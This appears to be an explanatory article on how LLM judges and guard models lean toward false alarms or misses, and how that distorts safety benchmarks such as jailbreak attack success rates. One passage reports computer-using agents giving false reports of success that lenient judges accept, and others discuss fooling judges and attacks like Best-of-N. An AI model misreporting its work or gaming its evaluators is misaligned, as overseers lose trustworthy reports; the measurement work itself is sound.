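Petty and colleagues also had GPT-5 classify the reasoning that the GPT-4.1 models wrote before answering. On longer strings, the models less often worked through the rules and more often used shortcuts, such as judging by the string's length. These shortcuts may explain the errors, but the finding doesn't prove it. Long strings are also harder, so a model may just give a default answer when it can't solve the problem.

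Experiments that insert meaningless text give stronger evidence that surface features cause errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or stock phrases that introduce reasoning raised the average rate of false approvals to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. The rates were 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. Such text contains no answer to grade, so the judge can only have approved it because of its form.

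Judges of computer-using agents may be misled by the agent's own account of its work. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions and left only the screenshots, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as change when the same judge repeats the task. Sun and colleagues infer that judges are lenient because they accept agents' false reports of success. This is plausible because the experiment shows that judges rely on the text, but the text also contains information that a good judge needs.

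### No threshold to adjust

The user of a classifier that gives each item a score, such as the guard model of Ovalle and colleagues, can lower the threshold to catch more harmful items, but this also causes more false alarms. A language model that only writes "yes" or "no" makes the same trade-off, but its user can't see or set the threshold.

Prompting a model to make a different trade-off between false alarms and misses doesn't work reliably. In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) told two models that one type of error was worse than the other. The models judged whether sentences were grammatical and whether abstracts supported claims from clinical trials. Emphasizing false alarms did not produce a useful gain in precision on either task. For Llama-3.2-3B on the grammar task, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.76 and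 recall from 0.55 to 0.46. Emphasizing misses raised recall for both models on the grammar task, but for neither on the clinical task.

A similar request did work for De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. They asked models to detect five grammatical features in conversations, then had each model write itself a new prompt that put precision first. For GPT-4.1 mini, average precision rose from 0.51 to 0.61 and average recall fell from 0.92 to 0.75, while average F1 rose only from 0.62 to 0.65.

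The trade-off can also shift unintentionally. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models look for errors in mathematical solutions. In some trials, the conversation contained an earlier exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. The models' false alarm rate on correct solutions was then 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length, although the instructions for the new task were identical.

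Fewer false alarms could mean that a model has become better at finding errors or more reluctant to report them. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore also tested solutions that did contain errors. They used both results to calculate the model's ability to tell correct and incorrect solutions apart and its threshold for reporting an error. The threshold rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the increase remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. The ability to tell the solutions apart did not change significantly in any combination, though the test for it was only half as sensitive. The higher threshold was not necessarily harmful, because the models had already been raising many false alarms.

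Users can restore an adjustable threshold in several ways. The cheapest is to read the probabilities that a model calculates for each possible next token (a word or part of one) before it writes its answer. The score is then:

p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no"))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.60, the model will normally write "no", but the item's score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or 0.33. A user who wants to miss fewer harmful items could flag every item that scores above 0.20, including this one. Yoon and colleagues caution that providers of closed models may stop sharing these probabilities, and that findings differ on how well a model's confidence reflects whether it is right.

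Another option is to ask the same question several times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. Mazaheri and Mazaheri drew eight answers per solution because a single fixed answer would hide small shifts in the threshold.

Yoon and colleagues had the model compare items in pairs instead, and used the Elo system from chess to turn the results into ratings. Every item starts near 1,000 points. If items A and B have ratings a and b, the expected chance that the model prefers A is:

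P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A gains 32 × (1 − P) points if the model chooses it and loses 32 × P if not. If two items have 1,000 points each, the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. An item that is already 200 points ahead gains only about 8 points for winning. After many rounds, the user can rank the items by rating and set a threshold anywhere in the ranking.

On the clinical task, this raised the F1 of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.50 to 0.67 and that of GPT-4o mini from 0.70 to 0.75. Yoon and colleagues chose the best threshold on the same items they used for scoring, so the gains would probably be smaller on new data. Results levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds, each of which takes about as much computation as judging every item once.

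A score doesn't make the model better at telling the classes apart. It lets the user decide how to divide the errors between them.

### Unreadable answers and refusals

A last possible cause is the software that reads the verdicts. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing because the judge's output did not have the required format. For example, a judge might write "partially valid" or misquote the feedback it was judging. Matching such outputs more flexibly reduced the share of missing verdicts to 3.5%.

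How missing verdicts are handled can change per-class precision considerably. Suppose 9.7% of verdicts are missing at random for the judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback.

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Precision of "invalid" | Recall of "invalid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Count them as "valid" | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
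| Count them as "invalid" | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Counting missing verdicts as "invalid" halves the precision of the "invalid" label because most of the feedback is valid. This default also explains why the majority vote improved so much after the repairs. The majority vote accepted feedback only if at least eight of the 14 judges labeled it "valid", so every missing verdict counted against acceptance. The minority veto was largely unaffected because it counted only explicit "invalid" votes.

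Formatting problems can be far more common than 9.7%. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to sort 900 texts about elections into six types of manipulation. They counted a text as "inconclusive" if none of six attempts gave an answer in the right format. This happened for 1.4% of texts with a plain prompt, but for 52.9% when the prompt included two examples of each type. Of these 476 inconclusive texts, 337 were due to formatting errors. Some answers contained a usable label but didn't put it first, as the software required (for example, "Classification: Conspiracy").

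Missing verdicts are unlikely to be random. Some of the unreadable answers in *FLARE* stated that the text contained no manipulation, which was not one of the six options. In a yes-or-no test, discarding such answers would remove mostly "no" verdicts. Another 13 texts got no response under any of the three prompts tested, and Madhavan and colleagues say that such texts typically trigger safety filters or exceed the model's abilities. If a harm judge refuses to classify the most harmful items, leaving them out would make its recall look better than it is. This is a conjecture, since *FLARE* did not measure errors by class. In the logic test by Hasan and colleagues, however, unclear answers were about equally common whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no".

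Developers can prevent formatting errors by restricting the model's output to the permitted answers. Hasan and colleagues did this for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had not followed the requested format up to 96% of the time. This made all its answers readable, but the model still strongly favoured "no".

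## Is precision or recall the better sign of a lopsided judge?

When a judge favours one answer, both precision and recall can differ between the two classes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* that accuracy and macro-F1 mask such asymmetries and that per-class recall reveals them better than precision does. This holds for judges that barely outperform guessing, as most of theirs did. When a judge does clearly better than guessing, favouring one answer also creates a gap in precision, even if the two classes are the same size.

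### Judging personality from text

Di Cursi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four small open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma and Phi-3) whether texts from three collections expressed each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models had to answer 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent".

| Collection | Texts | Share with the trait, depending on the trait |
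|---|---|---|
| Essays (stream-of-consciousness writing) | 2,467 | 50–53% |
| MyPersonality (Facebook updates, merged by user) | about 250 | 38–70% |
| Pandora (Reddit posts) | 14,221 | 18–45% |

The shares in Pandora are low partly because the researchers converted scores from 1 to 100 into yes-or-no labels and counted only high scores as "present".

A simple prompt asked only for the digit. A detailed prompt added a description of the trait, typical behaviours and lists of adjectives. GPT-4 received only a simple prompt, so there were 135 experiments.

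Only 13 of the 135 results had F1 scores of at least 0.5 for both classes, which is what tossing a coin achieves on balanced data. Seven of the 13 concerned agreeableness, and accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.61. The best result was Mistral's for agreeableness on Facebook, with recalls of 0.60 for "present" and 0.62 for "absent". With 250 texts, the margin of error for its accuracy is about 6 points either way. Because it is also the best of 135 results, a repeat would probably score lower.

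Detailed prompts almost always raised recall for "present" and lowered it for "absent", as in these three cases from Essays.

| Model and trait | Prompt | Accuracy | Recall, present / absent | Precision, present / absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, openness | Simple | 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| | Detailed | 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1, agreeableness | Simple | 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
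| | Detailed | 0.56 | 0.73 / 0.36 | 0.57 / 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1, conscientiousness | Simple | 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| | Detailed | 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.34 | 0.54 / 0.57 |

Recall changed by 10 to 20 points, while precision changed by at most 6. The shift sometimes helped. For example, with the simple prompt, Mistral had leaned heavily towards "absent" when judging agreeableness on Facebook, and the detailed prompt cancelled this out.

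Detailed prompts also helped Phi-3 give valid answers. Di Cursi and colleagues counted an output as valid only if it was a 0 or 1 or began with one. Phi-3 failed this test on 80% to 85% of the essays with the simple prompt, depending on the trait, and on none with the detailed prompt. On Pandora, however, the detailed prompt raised Llama 3.1's invalid outputs from under 0.5% to between 1.5% and 2.7%. GPT-4 gave no valid answer for 4.8% of the Pandora posts. A manual check of some failures suggested that GPT-4's came from safety filters, and Phi-3's from refusals and rambling or incoherent answers.

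The researchers discarded invalid outputs and scored each model on the rest. For Phi-3 on Essays, this left about 400 of the 2,467 texts. Phi-3's recall of "present" for conscientiousness was 0.80 on those texts and 0.49 on the full collection with the detailed prompt. This runs against the general pattern, but the two figures come from different sets of texts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

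### Why guessing produces this pattern

Di Cursi and colleagues observed that precision gaps largely followed the label distribution and were near zero on Essays, where the labels are balanced. Recall gaps varied widely. They inferred that poor recall, rather than poor precision, caused the low F1 scores.

Any judge close to chance must produce this pattern. Let p be the prevalence and f the flag rate, with "present" as the positive class. If the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, the judge outputs "present" equally often whether or not the text has the trait.

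1. Among texts with the trait, it says "present" for a share f. Recall of "present" is therefore f.
2. Among texts without the trait, it says "absent" for a share 1 − f, which is the recall of "absent".
3. The texts it labels "present" are in effect a random sample of all texts, so a share p of them has the trait. Precision of "present" is p.
4. By the same reasoning, precision of "absent" is 1 − p.

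When a judge guesses, its recall depends only on how strongly it favors one answer, and its precision depends only on the dataset. Favoring one answer more strongly doesn't change the precision for either class, as long as the judge gives each answer at least some of the time.

One of the highest accuracies in the study fits this description. With the detailed prompt, Llama 3.1 reached 0.63 on openness in the Facebook collection, where 70% of the texts have the trait. Its recall was 0.82 for "present" and 0.18 for "absent", and its precision was 0.70 and 0.30, the same values it would get by saying "present" to a random 82% of the texts. Always saying "present" would have given an accuracy of 0.70. With the simple prompt, accuracy was lower, at 0.59, but the recalls of 0.61 and 0.53 suggest that the verdicts contained some information. The difference between the prompts is uncertain because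 only 72 of the texts Llama 3.1 judged lacked the trait.

A legal test gives similar results. Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, had models mark 480 statements from a patent attorney exam as true or false. One deployment of Llama 3.1 8B answered "true" to 44% of the statements, and another to 22%. Since 46% of the statements were true, guessing at random at those rates would give recalls of 0.44 and 0.22 and a precision of 0.46 in both cases. The reported recalls were 0.44 and 0.25, and the precisions were 0.45 and 0.50.

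Khera and colleagues also recommend recall as the most diagnostic measure because it varied more between models than accuracy and F1 did. But when judges guess, their recall for a class depends only on how often they pick that class, so the variation doesn't show which judge is better.

### When the verdicts carry information

Youden's J, the sum of the two recalls minus 1, measures how much the verdicts reveal about the truth. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls it "informedness" and shows that recall and precision each consist of their chance value plus a term that disappears when the judge guesses. Written with J throughout, the formulas are:

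- recall of "present" = f + J(1 − p)
- recall of "absent" = (1 − f) + Jp
- precision of "present" = p + Jp(1 − p) / f
- precision of "absent" = (1 − p) + Jp(1 − p) / (1 − f)

On balanced data, a judge's ability to tell the two classes apart adds the same amount, J/2, to both recalls, where J is the sum of the recalls minus 1. The gap between the recalls is then 2f − 1, where f is the share of positive verdicts. It measures only how much the judge favors one verdict, however good the judge is. In precision, the added term is divided by how often the judge gives each verdict, so the rarer verdict gains more.

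The next table shows four judges on balanced data that all say "present" 70% of the time.

| J | Accuracy | Recall, present / absent | Recall gap | Precision, present / absent | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.29 |

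All four lean equally far towards "present", yet the precision gap grows from 0 to 0.29 as the judge improves. A small precision gap on balanced data can therefore mean either that the judge favours neither class or that it can barely tell the classes apart.

The personality study contains an exception to the rule that balanced labels give balanced precision. On neuroticism in Essays, where half the texts have the trait, Llama 3.1 with the simple prompt had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.51 for "present", but a recall of 0.09 and a precision of 0.66 for "absent". J was only about 0.05, but because the model labeled only about 165 essays "absent", even that small amount of information raised the precision of that label well above one half.

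Among the stronger models in the patent test, DeepSeek-v3 leaned towards "true", with a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.55 for that label. Its accuracy of 0.61 implies a precision of about 0.77 for "false".

### Newer models

The five models in the personality study date from 2023 and 2024, several generations behind the models of December 2026. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, repeated the task with newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini on the full set of essays. Agreement with the labels was still weak. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.04 to 0.22 across the five traits.

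They don't report per-class recall, but we can estimate from their figures how lopsided the model's answers were. On balanced labels, kappa equals J, and the correlation between verdicts and labels equals kappa divided by 2√(f(1 − f)), where f is the share of essays given one of the two answers. For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.115 and kappa was 0.044, so GPT-5.4-mini must have given the same answer for about 96% of the essays. The figures don't show which answer that was, but they imply a precision of about 0.51 for the common answer and 0.79 for the rare one. For conscientiousness, both measures were 0.220, so the same model gave the two answers about equally often on the same essays.

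Judges that are rarely wrong can also be lopsided. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, compare 600 answers to difficult questions with the correct answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%, although the reference labels came partly from the judges' own near-unanimous votes. Detailed prompts reduced wrong approvals as a share of all errors by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy rarely changed much.

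Detailed prompts had the opposite effect in the personality study, so added detail does not always push a judge towards "yes". The effect here is also smaller than it looks in percentages, because an accuracy of 96.5% means about 21 errors, and 56% of those is 12 verdicts. If half the answers were correct, turning 12 misses into false alarms would change the recall of each class by only 4 points.

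Other recent evaluations report too little to separate leaning from class size. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about medical records, gives GPT-5.5 an F1 of 0.83 for "yes" and 0.76 for "no", alongside two labels for indeterminate cases. Either prevalence or leaning could explain the difference between "yes" and "no". *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) is more informative. Most models had relatively high precision for "recommended" but low recall for papers that experts had not recommended, a sign that they recommended too freely.

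### What each measure diagnoses

Recall shows how a judge treats each kind of item only when it is available for both classes. In the dialect study by De Timmerman and colleagues, three model set-ups looked for habitual "be", as in "he be walking to school", in 100 conversation excerpts. All three found all 12 excerpts that contained it, so their recall for "present" was 1.00. Precision for "present" was 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, 0.75 for the same model without reasoning and 0.50 for GPT-4.1 mini. The set-ups raised 0, 4 and 12 false alarms respectively among the other 88 excerpts, giving recalls of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.86 for "absent". Precision for "present" and recall for "absent" both reveal the over-flagging, but precision shows it more clearly because the feature is rare.

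When the classes differ in size, the recall gap can also mislead readers about which answer a judge overuses. Judge A in the test by Collot and colleagues flagged 196 items when only 83 were violations, but its recall was 76% on violations and 85% on the other items, which makes it look slightly reluctant to flag. Comparing the flag rate with the prevalence of violations avoids this mistake.

Precision shows how far a user can trust a given verdict in a given dataset. It can differ sharply between the two answers even when the judge barely favors either one. Azamnouri (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, used a language model to decide whether job postings asked for communication skills. Recall was 0.86 for "present" and 0.92 for "absent", but precision was 0.97 for "present" and 0.71 for "absent". These scores are consistent with 36 postings that asked for such skills, five of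 them judged "absent", and 13 that did not, one of them judged "present". The five errors are a small share of the 36 postings, but they make up 5 of the 17 "absent" verdicts.

Powers points out that the two recalls and the prevalence together determine every other ratio in the confusion matrix, as do the two precisions and the flag rate. The recalls alone are not enough, because precision also depends on prevalence. With the same recalls but equal numbers of both kinds of posting, the precision of "absent" would have been 0.87 instead of 0.71.

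## What do lopsided errors do to safety test results?

Safety tests combine many yes-or-no verdicts into one published rate, so errors that fall mostly on one side push that rate up or down. The most common of these rates is the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on eliciting harmful output from language models, and 66 of them report it. Only 13 use human annotation to decide what counts as a success. The others rely on various kinds of automated judges, whose errors become part of the result.

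### How errors enter the success rate

When a judge model measures attack success rate, its false alarms raise the rate and its misses lower it. Which error matters more depends on how often the model under test gives harmful answers. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a well-defended model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests, the measured rate is 9.25%, and about half of the counted successes are false alarms. Without its defences, the same model gives harmful answers to 90% of requests, and the measured rate is 81.5%. The defences therefore lower the true rate by 85 percentage points but the measured rate by only about 72.

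These errors shrink the reported difference between the two models but don't reverse their order. If a judge does better than guessing, the order can reverse only through sampling error or because the judge's error rates differ between models or between attacks.

False alarms matter more when a test allows several attempts per request. Many tests count a request as successful if the judge flags any of the responses to it. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and 100 safe responses, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, if the errors are independent. Misses matter less, because a judge that overlooks half the harmful responses will probably still flag at least one if there are several.

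### Four judges on the same responses

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Yang Gao compared four judges with human majority labels on 596 responses from the validation data of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, fine-tuned for this task. The other three were small general-purpose models prompted to answer "Yes" or "No".

Gao published precision, recall, F1 and accuracy. Only one set of counts fits these figures, with 270 harmful and 326 safe responses, though one accuracy differs by 0.001.

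| Judge | TP | FP | FN | TN | Attack success rate | Precision of "harmful" | Precision of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 7 | 274 | 52.9% | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 95 | 285 | 36.2% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 223 | 323 | 8.4% | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 254 | 324 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Human majority | | | | | 45.3% | | |

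The same responses would produce a published success rate of 53% with one judge and 3% with another. All four judges have a precision of at least 0.81 for "harmful", so a reader who saw only those figures would have little reason for concern. The precision of "safe", which the paper doesn't report, ranges from 0.98 down to 0.56 for Qwen2.5-3B. Since 55% of the responses in this set are safe, a "safe" verdict from Qwen2.5-3B adds almost no information.

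Gao concludes that dedicated classifiers flag too many responses and prompted models too few. The data support this for the four judges tested, but provide little evidence about judges in general. The prompted models have only a few billion parameters, and Gao ran them in compressed 4-bit form with an untuned prompt. The compressed classifier gave the same verdict as the original on 98.7% of items, but Gao reports no such check for the other three judges. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's developers had collected the test data to validate it. Precision would change on data with a different share of harmful responses.

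Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this gives 44.1%, close to the human figure of 45.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers a rate that is already far too low from 8.4% to 7.9%, because precision does not measure missed harm, a limitation Gao acknowledges.

People can also mislead judges deliberately, so error rates measured on ordinary responses may underestimate the real error rate when someone has an interest in the result.

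### The same judge can lean either way

Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to 1,040 responses from two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the responses as real successes. The published counts of misses and false alarms are enough to calculate the other figures for six of the judges.

| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Precision of "harmful" |
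|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 27 | 7 | 96.7% | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 3 | 97.8% | 6.3% | 0.69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 21 | 97.4% | 3.2% | 0.82 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 | 35 | 92.3% | 5.6% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5 | 16 | 16 | 96.9% | 4.6% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with criteria | 8 | 9 | 98.4% | 4.5% | 0.83 |
| Human labels | | | | 4.6% | |

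Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier have almost the same accuracy, but one counts twice as many successes as the other. OpenAI Moderation comes within one point of the success rate from human labels, even though only 13 of its 58 flags are correct, because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. Errors also cancel out for GPT-4o with the 1-to-5 scale, which matches the human rate exactly although a third of its flags are wrong.

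The HarmBench classifier flagged too much in Gao's test and too little in this one. Its precision was similar, at 0.84 and 0.82, but its recall was 0.97 in Gao's test and 0.56 in this one. Whether it flags too much or too little therefore depends on the responses and on what the human annotators count as harm.

The choice of judge also changed which model looked easier to attack. By the human labels, the two were about equally vulnerable, with attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Llama-3 looked safer than Llama-2 under the HarmBench classifier (1.9% against 4.4%) but less safe under OpenAI Moderation (7.7% against 3.5%). Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

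These reversals come from error rates that differ between the models. The classifier found 17 of the 22 real successes against Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama-3. Of the 16 it missed on Llama-3, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It processes only the response, so it can mistake a refusal that mentions a bomb for dangerous content.

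Wan and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack. All eight judges ranked it far above the weaker one, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the judge. Lopsided errors are therefore most likely to mislead readers when two models or methods have similar scores.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm rather than mistakes. Wan and colleagues required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news, but for weapons or hacking they counted any compliance that included steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. Another annotator might have used different criteria, and with only 48 successes, a few changed labels would noticeably alter precision and recall.

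### Newer judges

The judges in these two tests are small or old by the standards of December 2026. No published test appears to give all four counts for the strongest current models on a representative set of human-labelled responses. But several papers from the past year check their judges against people, and some also report the direction of the errors.

Two of these checks had similar agreement rates but opposite types of error. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five errors were false alarms. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 errors were misses. If both types of error were equally likely, five errors would all be of one type about 6% of the time, so the first result could be chance. A split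 as uneven as 13 to 1 would be much rarer, so chance is unlikely to explain the second.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes its published harm rates as mild underestimates, but the underestimate may be more than mild. In a sample of 100 responses that the judge had labelled safe, 13 were unsafe. Suppose the judge labels 10% of a model's responses unsafe. If 13% of the remaining responses are also unsafe, they add nearly 12 points, and the true harm rate is about 22%. The share of unsafe responses among "safe" verdicts is probably lower for a well-defended model, so 22% may be too high. But when most verdicts are "safe", even a small error rate among them can make the reported harm rate much too low.

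The same comparison included Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, which agreed with the human labels on only 82% of the responses, making 36 errors. The humans considered 56% of the sample unsafe. With the same 82% agreement, Sonnet 5 would have reported 74% as unsafe if all its errors were false alarms and 38% if all were misses.

Cohen's kappa and F1 both stay the same when the numbers of false alarms and misses are swapped, so neither shows whether a judge makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge and found a kappa of 0.86 with a human annotator on 185 responses. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test of national-security risks, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.82.

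A paper can report both kinds of error and still mislead if it divides them by the wrong total. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) validated its judge on 270 responses and reports a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. The last two figures are the 10 false alarms and 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. The false positive rate should be a share of the safe responses, and the false negative rate a share of the harmful ones, which makes both about 13%. The paper describes the judge as "rarely too strict", although the judge flagged roughly one safe response in eight. The table omits the precision of "safe", which is only about 72%.

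The most recent evidence on frontier models comes from *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability instead of text, to train small models to avoid harmful answers. Two annotators then labelled 200 responses from late in training. Jev had confidently passed 158 of them as safe, but the final human label was "harmful" for 10 of those. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the 10.

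Jev had been uncertain about another 40 responses, of which nine were harmful and 31 harmless. GPT-5.6-sol flagged eight of the harmless ones, so its precision in this group could not exceed 0.53 even if it caught all nine harmful responses. On the responses that Jev had passed, the frontier models made the opposite error and missed nearly all of the harmful ones.

These figures don't describe how frontier judges perform on ordinary responses, because Lee and colleagues chose the groups by how another judge had scored them. The human labels are also uncertain, because the annotators' agreement was low (a kappa of 0.21) and none of the 10 missed responses was labeled harmful by both. Still, the result suggests that a stronger second judge may not find what the first one missed. Older guard models have the same problem. On another dataset, Jev confidently missed 30 harmful responses, and Llama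 Guard 3 missed 15 of the same ones. If their errors were independent, the overlap would have been about three.

### Human labels on flagged responses only

Schwinn and colleagues collected far more human labels (6,642) for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), and concluded that judges are barely better than chance at evaluating attacks. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four models, both as plain requests and with four types of attack. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored the responses, and annotators rated only those it flagged as harmful. They rated from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful.

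Four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, then classified these responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, their average accuracy was only slightly above 50%. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's test, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For one judge, JailJudge, the researchers calculated the probability that it scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, this probability ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, while guessing would give 0.5.

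This poor performance is partly due to how the researchers selected responses. Most responses to harmful requests are clear refusals, which almost any judge labels correctly. StrongREJECT had already removed these, so the only harmless responses left were ones it had wrongly flagged. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and a second judge is right on 55 of those and on 99% of the rest. The second judge's accuracy is 55% on the flagged responses but about 95% on all 1,000. "Near chance" therefore describes how well judges separate real successes from false alarms among flagged responses, not their accuracy on all responses.

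Flagged responses are still an important group to study, because they make up the entire numerator of a success rate. The labels also put StrongREJECT's own precision on this sample at 0.22, after correcting an error in the paper. The paper lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It must be the percentages, because the paper also states that the number of responses falls with each step from score 1 to score 5. The three highest scores, which count as harmful, can therefore contain at most 60% of the responses.

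Nearly four out of five apparent successes in this sample were false alarms. The sample can't establish a general rate for StrongREJECT, because it mixes attacks, some of which produce thousands of responses per request. The precision also depends heavily on where annotators drew the line between an evasive answer (score 2) and partial compliance (score 3).

Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In their main example, Best-of-N, the attack with the highest reported rate, fell to last place. Best-of-N generates many responses to each request and selects the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful, so it has many chances to produce a false alarm. Using a single precision for all attacks would have lowered every rate by the same proportion and left the ranking unchanged.

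The new ranking accounts for false alarms but not for misses. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT classified as safe, so the study can't show whether StrongREJECT missed more harm from some attacks than from others. An attack whose successes are hard to recognize would still rank too low.

### What guard-model papers report first

Papers on guard models often report the figures that show which way a model leans, but not in the main table. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard model that classifies users' prompts. It has three versions, each trained on a different dataset. The main table gives only the F1 of "unsafe", while precision, recall and both error rates are in an appendix. Two of the versions compare as follows on the AEGIS2.0 test set. The precision of "unsafe" in the second row and both precisions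 of "safe" are calculated from the other published figures.

| Training data | F1 of "unsafe" | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed | Precision of "unsafe" | Precision of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.82 | 38% | 8% | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ToxicChat | 0.80 | 13% | 26% | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The two versions have similar F1 scores but nearly opposite precisions. The first has a slightly higher F1 despite its lower accuracy (0.78 compared with 0.80), because F1 for "unsafe" does not count safe prompts that were correctly passed. A company choosing between them from the main table would not know that the first blocks three times as many safe prompts.

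In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and final responses. Their main table gives only F1, and a later figure shows the error rates. On final responses, LlamaGuard-2 and LlamaGuard-4 have nearly the same F1 (63.4% and 62.9%), but according to the error analysis, LlamaGuard-2 errs mostly by blocking safe content and LlamaGuard-4 by letting unsafe content through. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe a high F1 as a sign that a model blocks unsafe content while letting safe content pass. Their reference labels come mostly from a majority vote of three language models, so some of the errors may reflect disagreement between models rather than real mistakes.

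*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of 19 guard models, reports recall next to F1, so readers can calculate precision. On one set of workplace texts, MDJudge 2 and the smaller Granite Guardian model both have an F1 of 0.80, but their recalls are 0.71 and 0.89. If each F1 comes from a single confusion matrix, their precisions are about 0.93 and 0.73.

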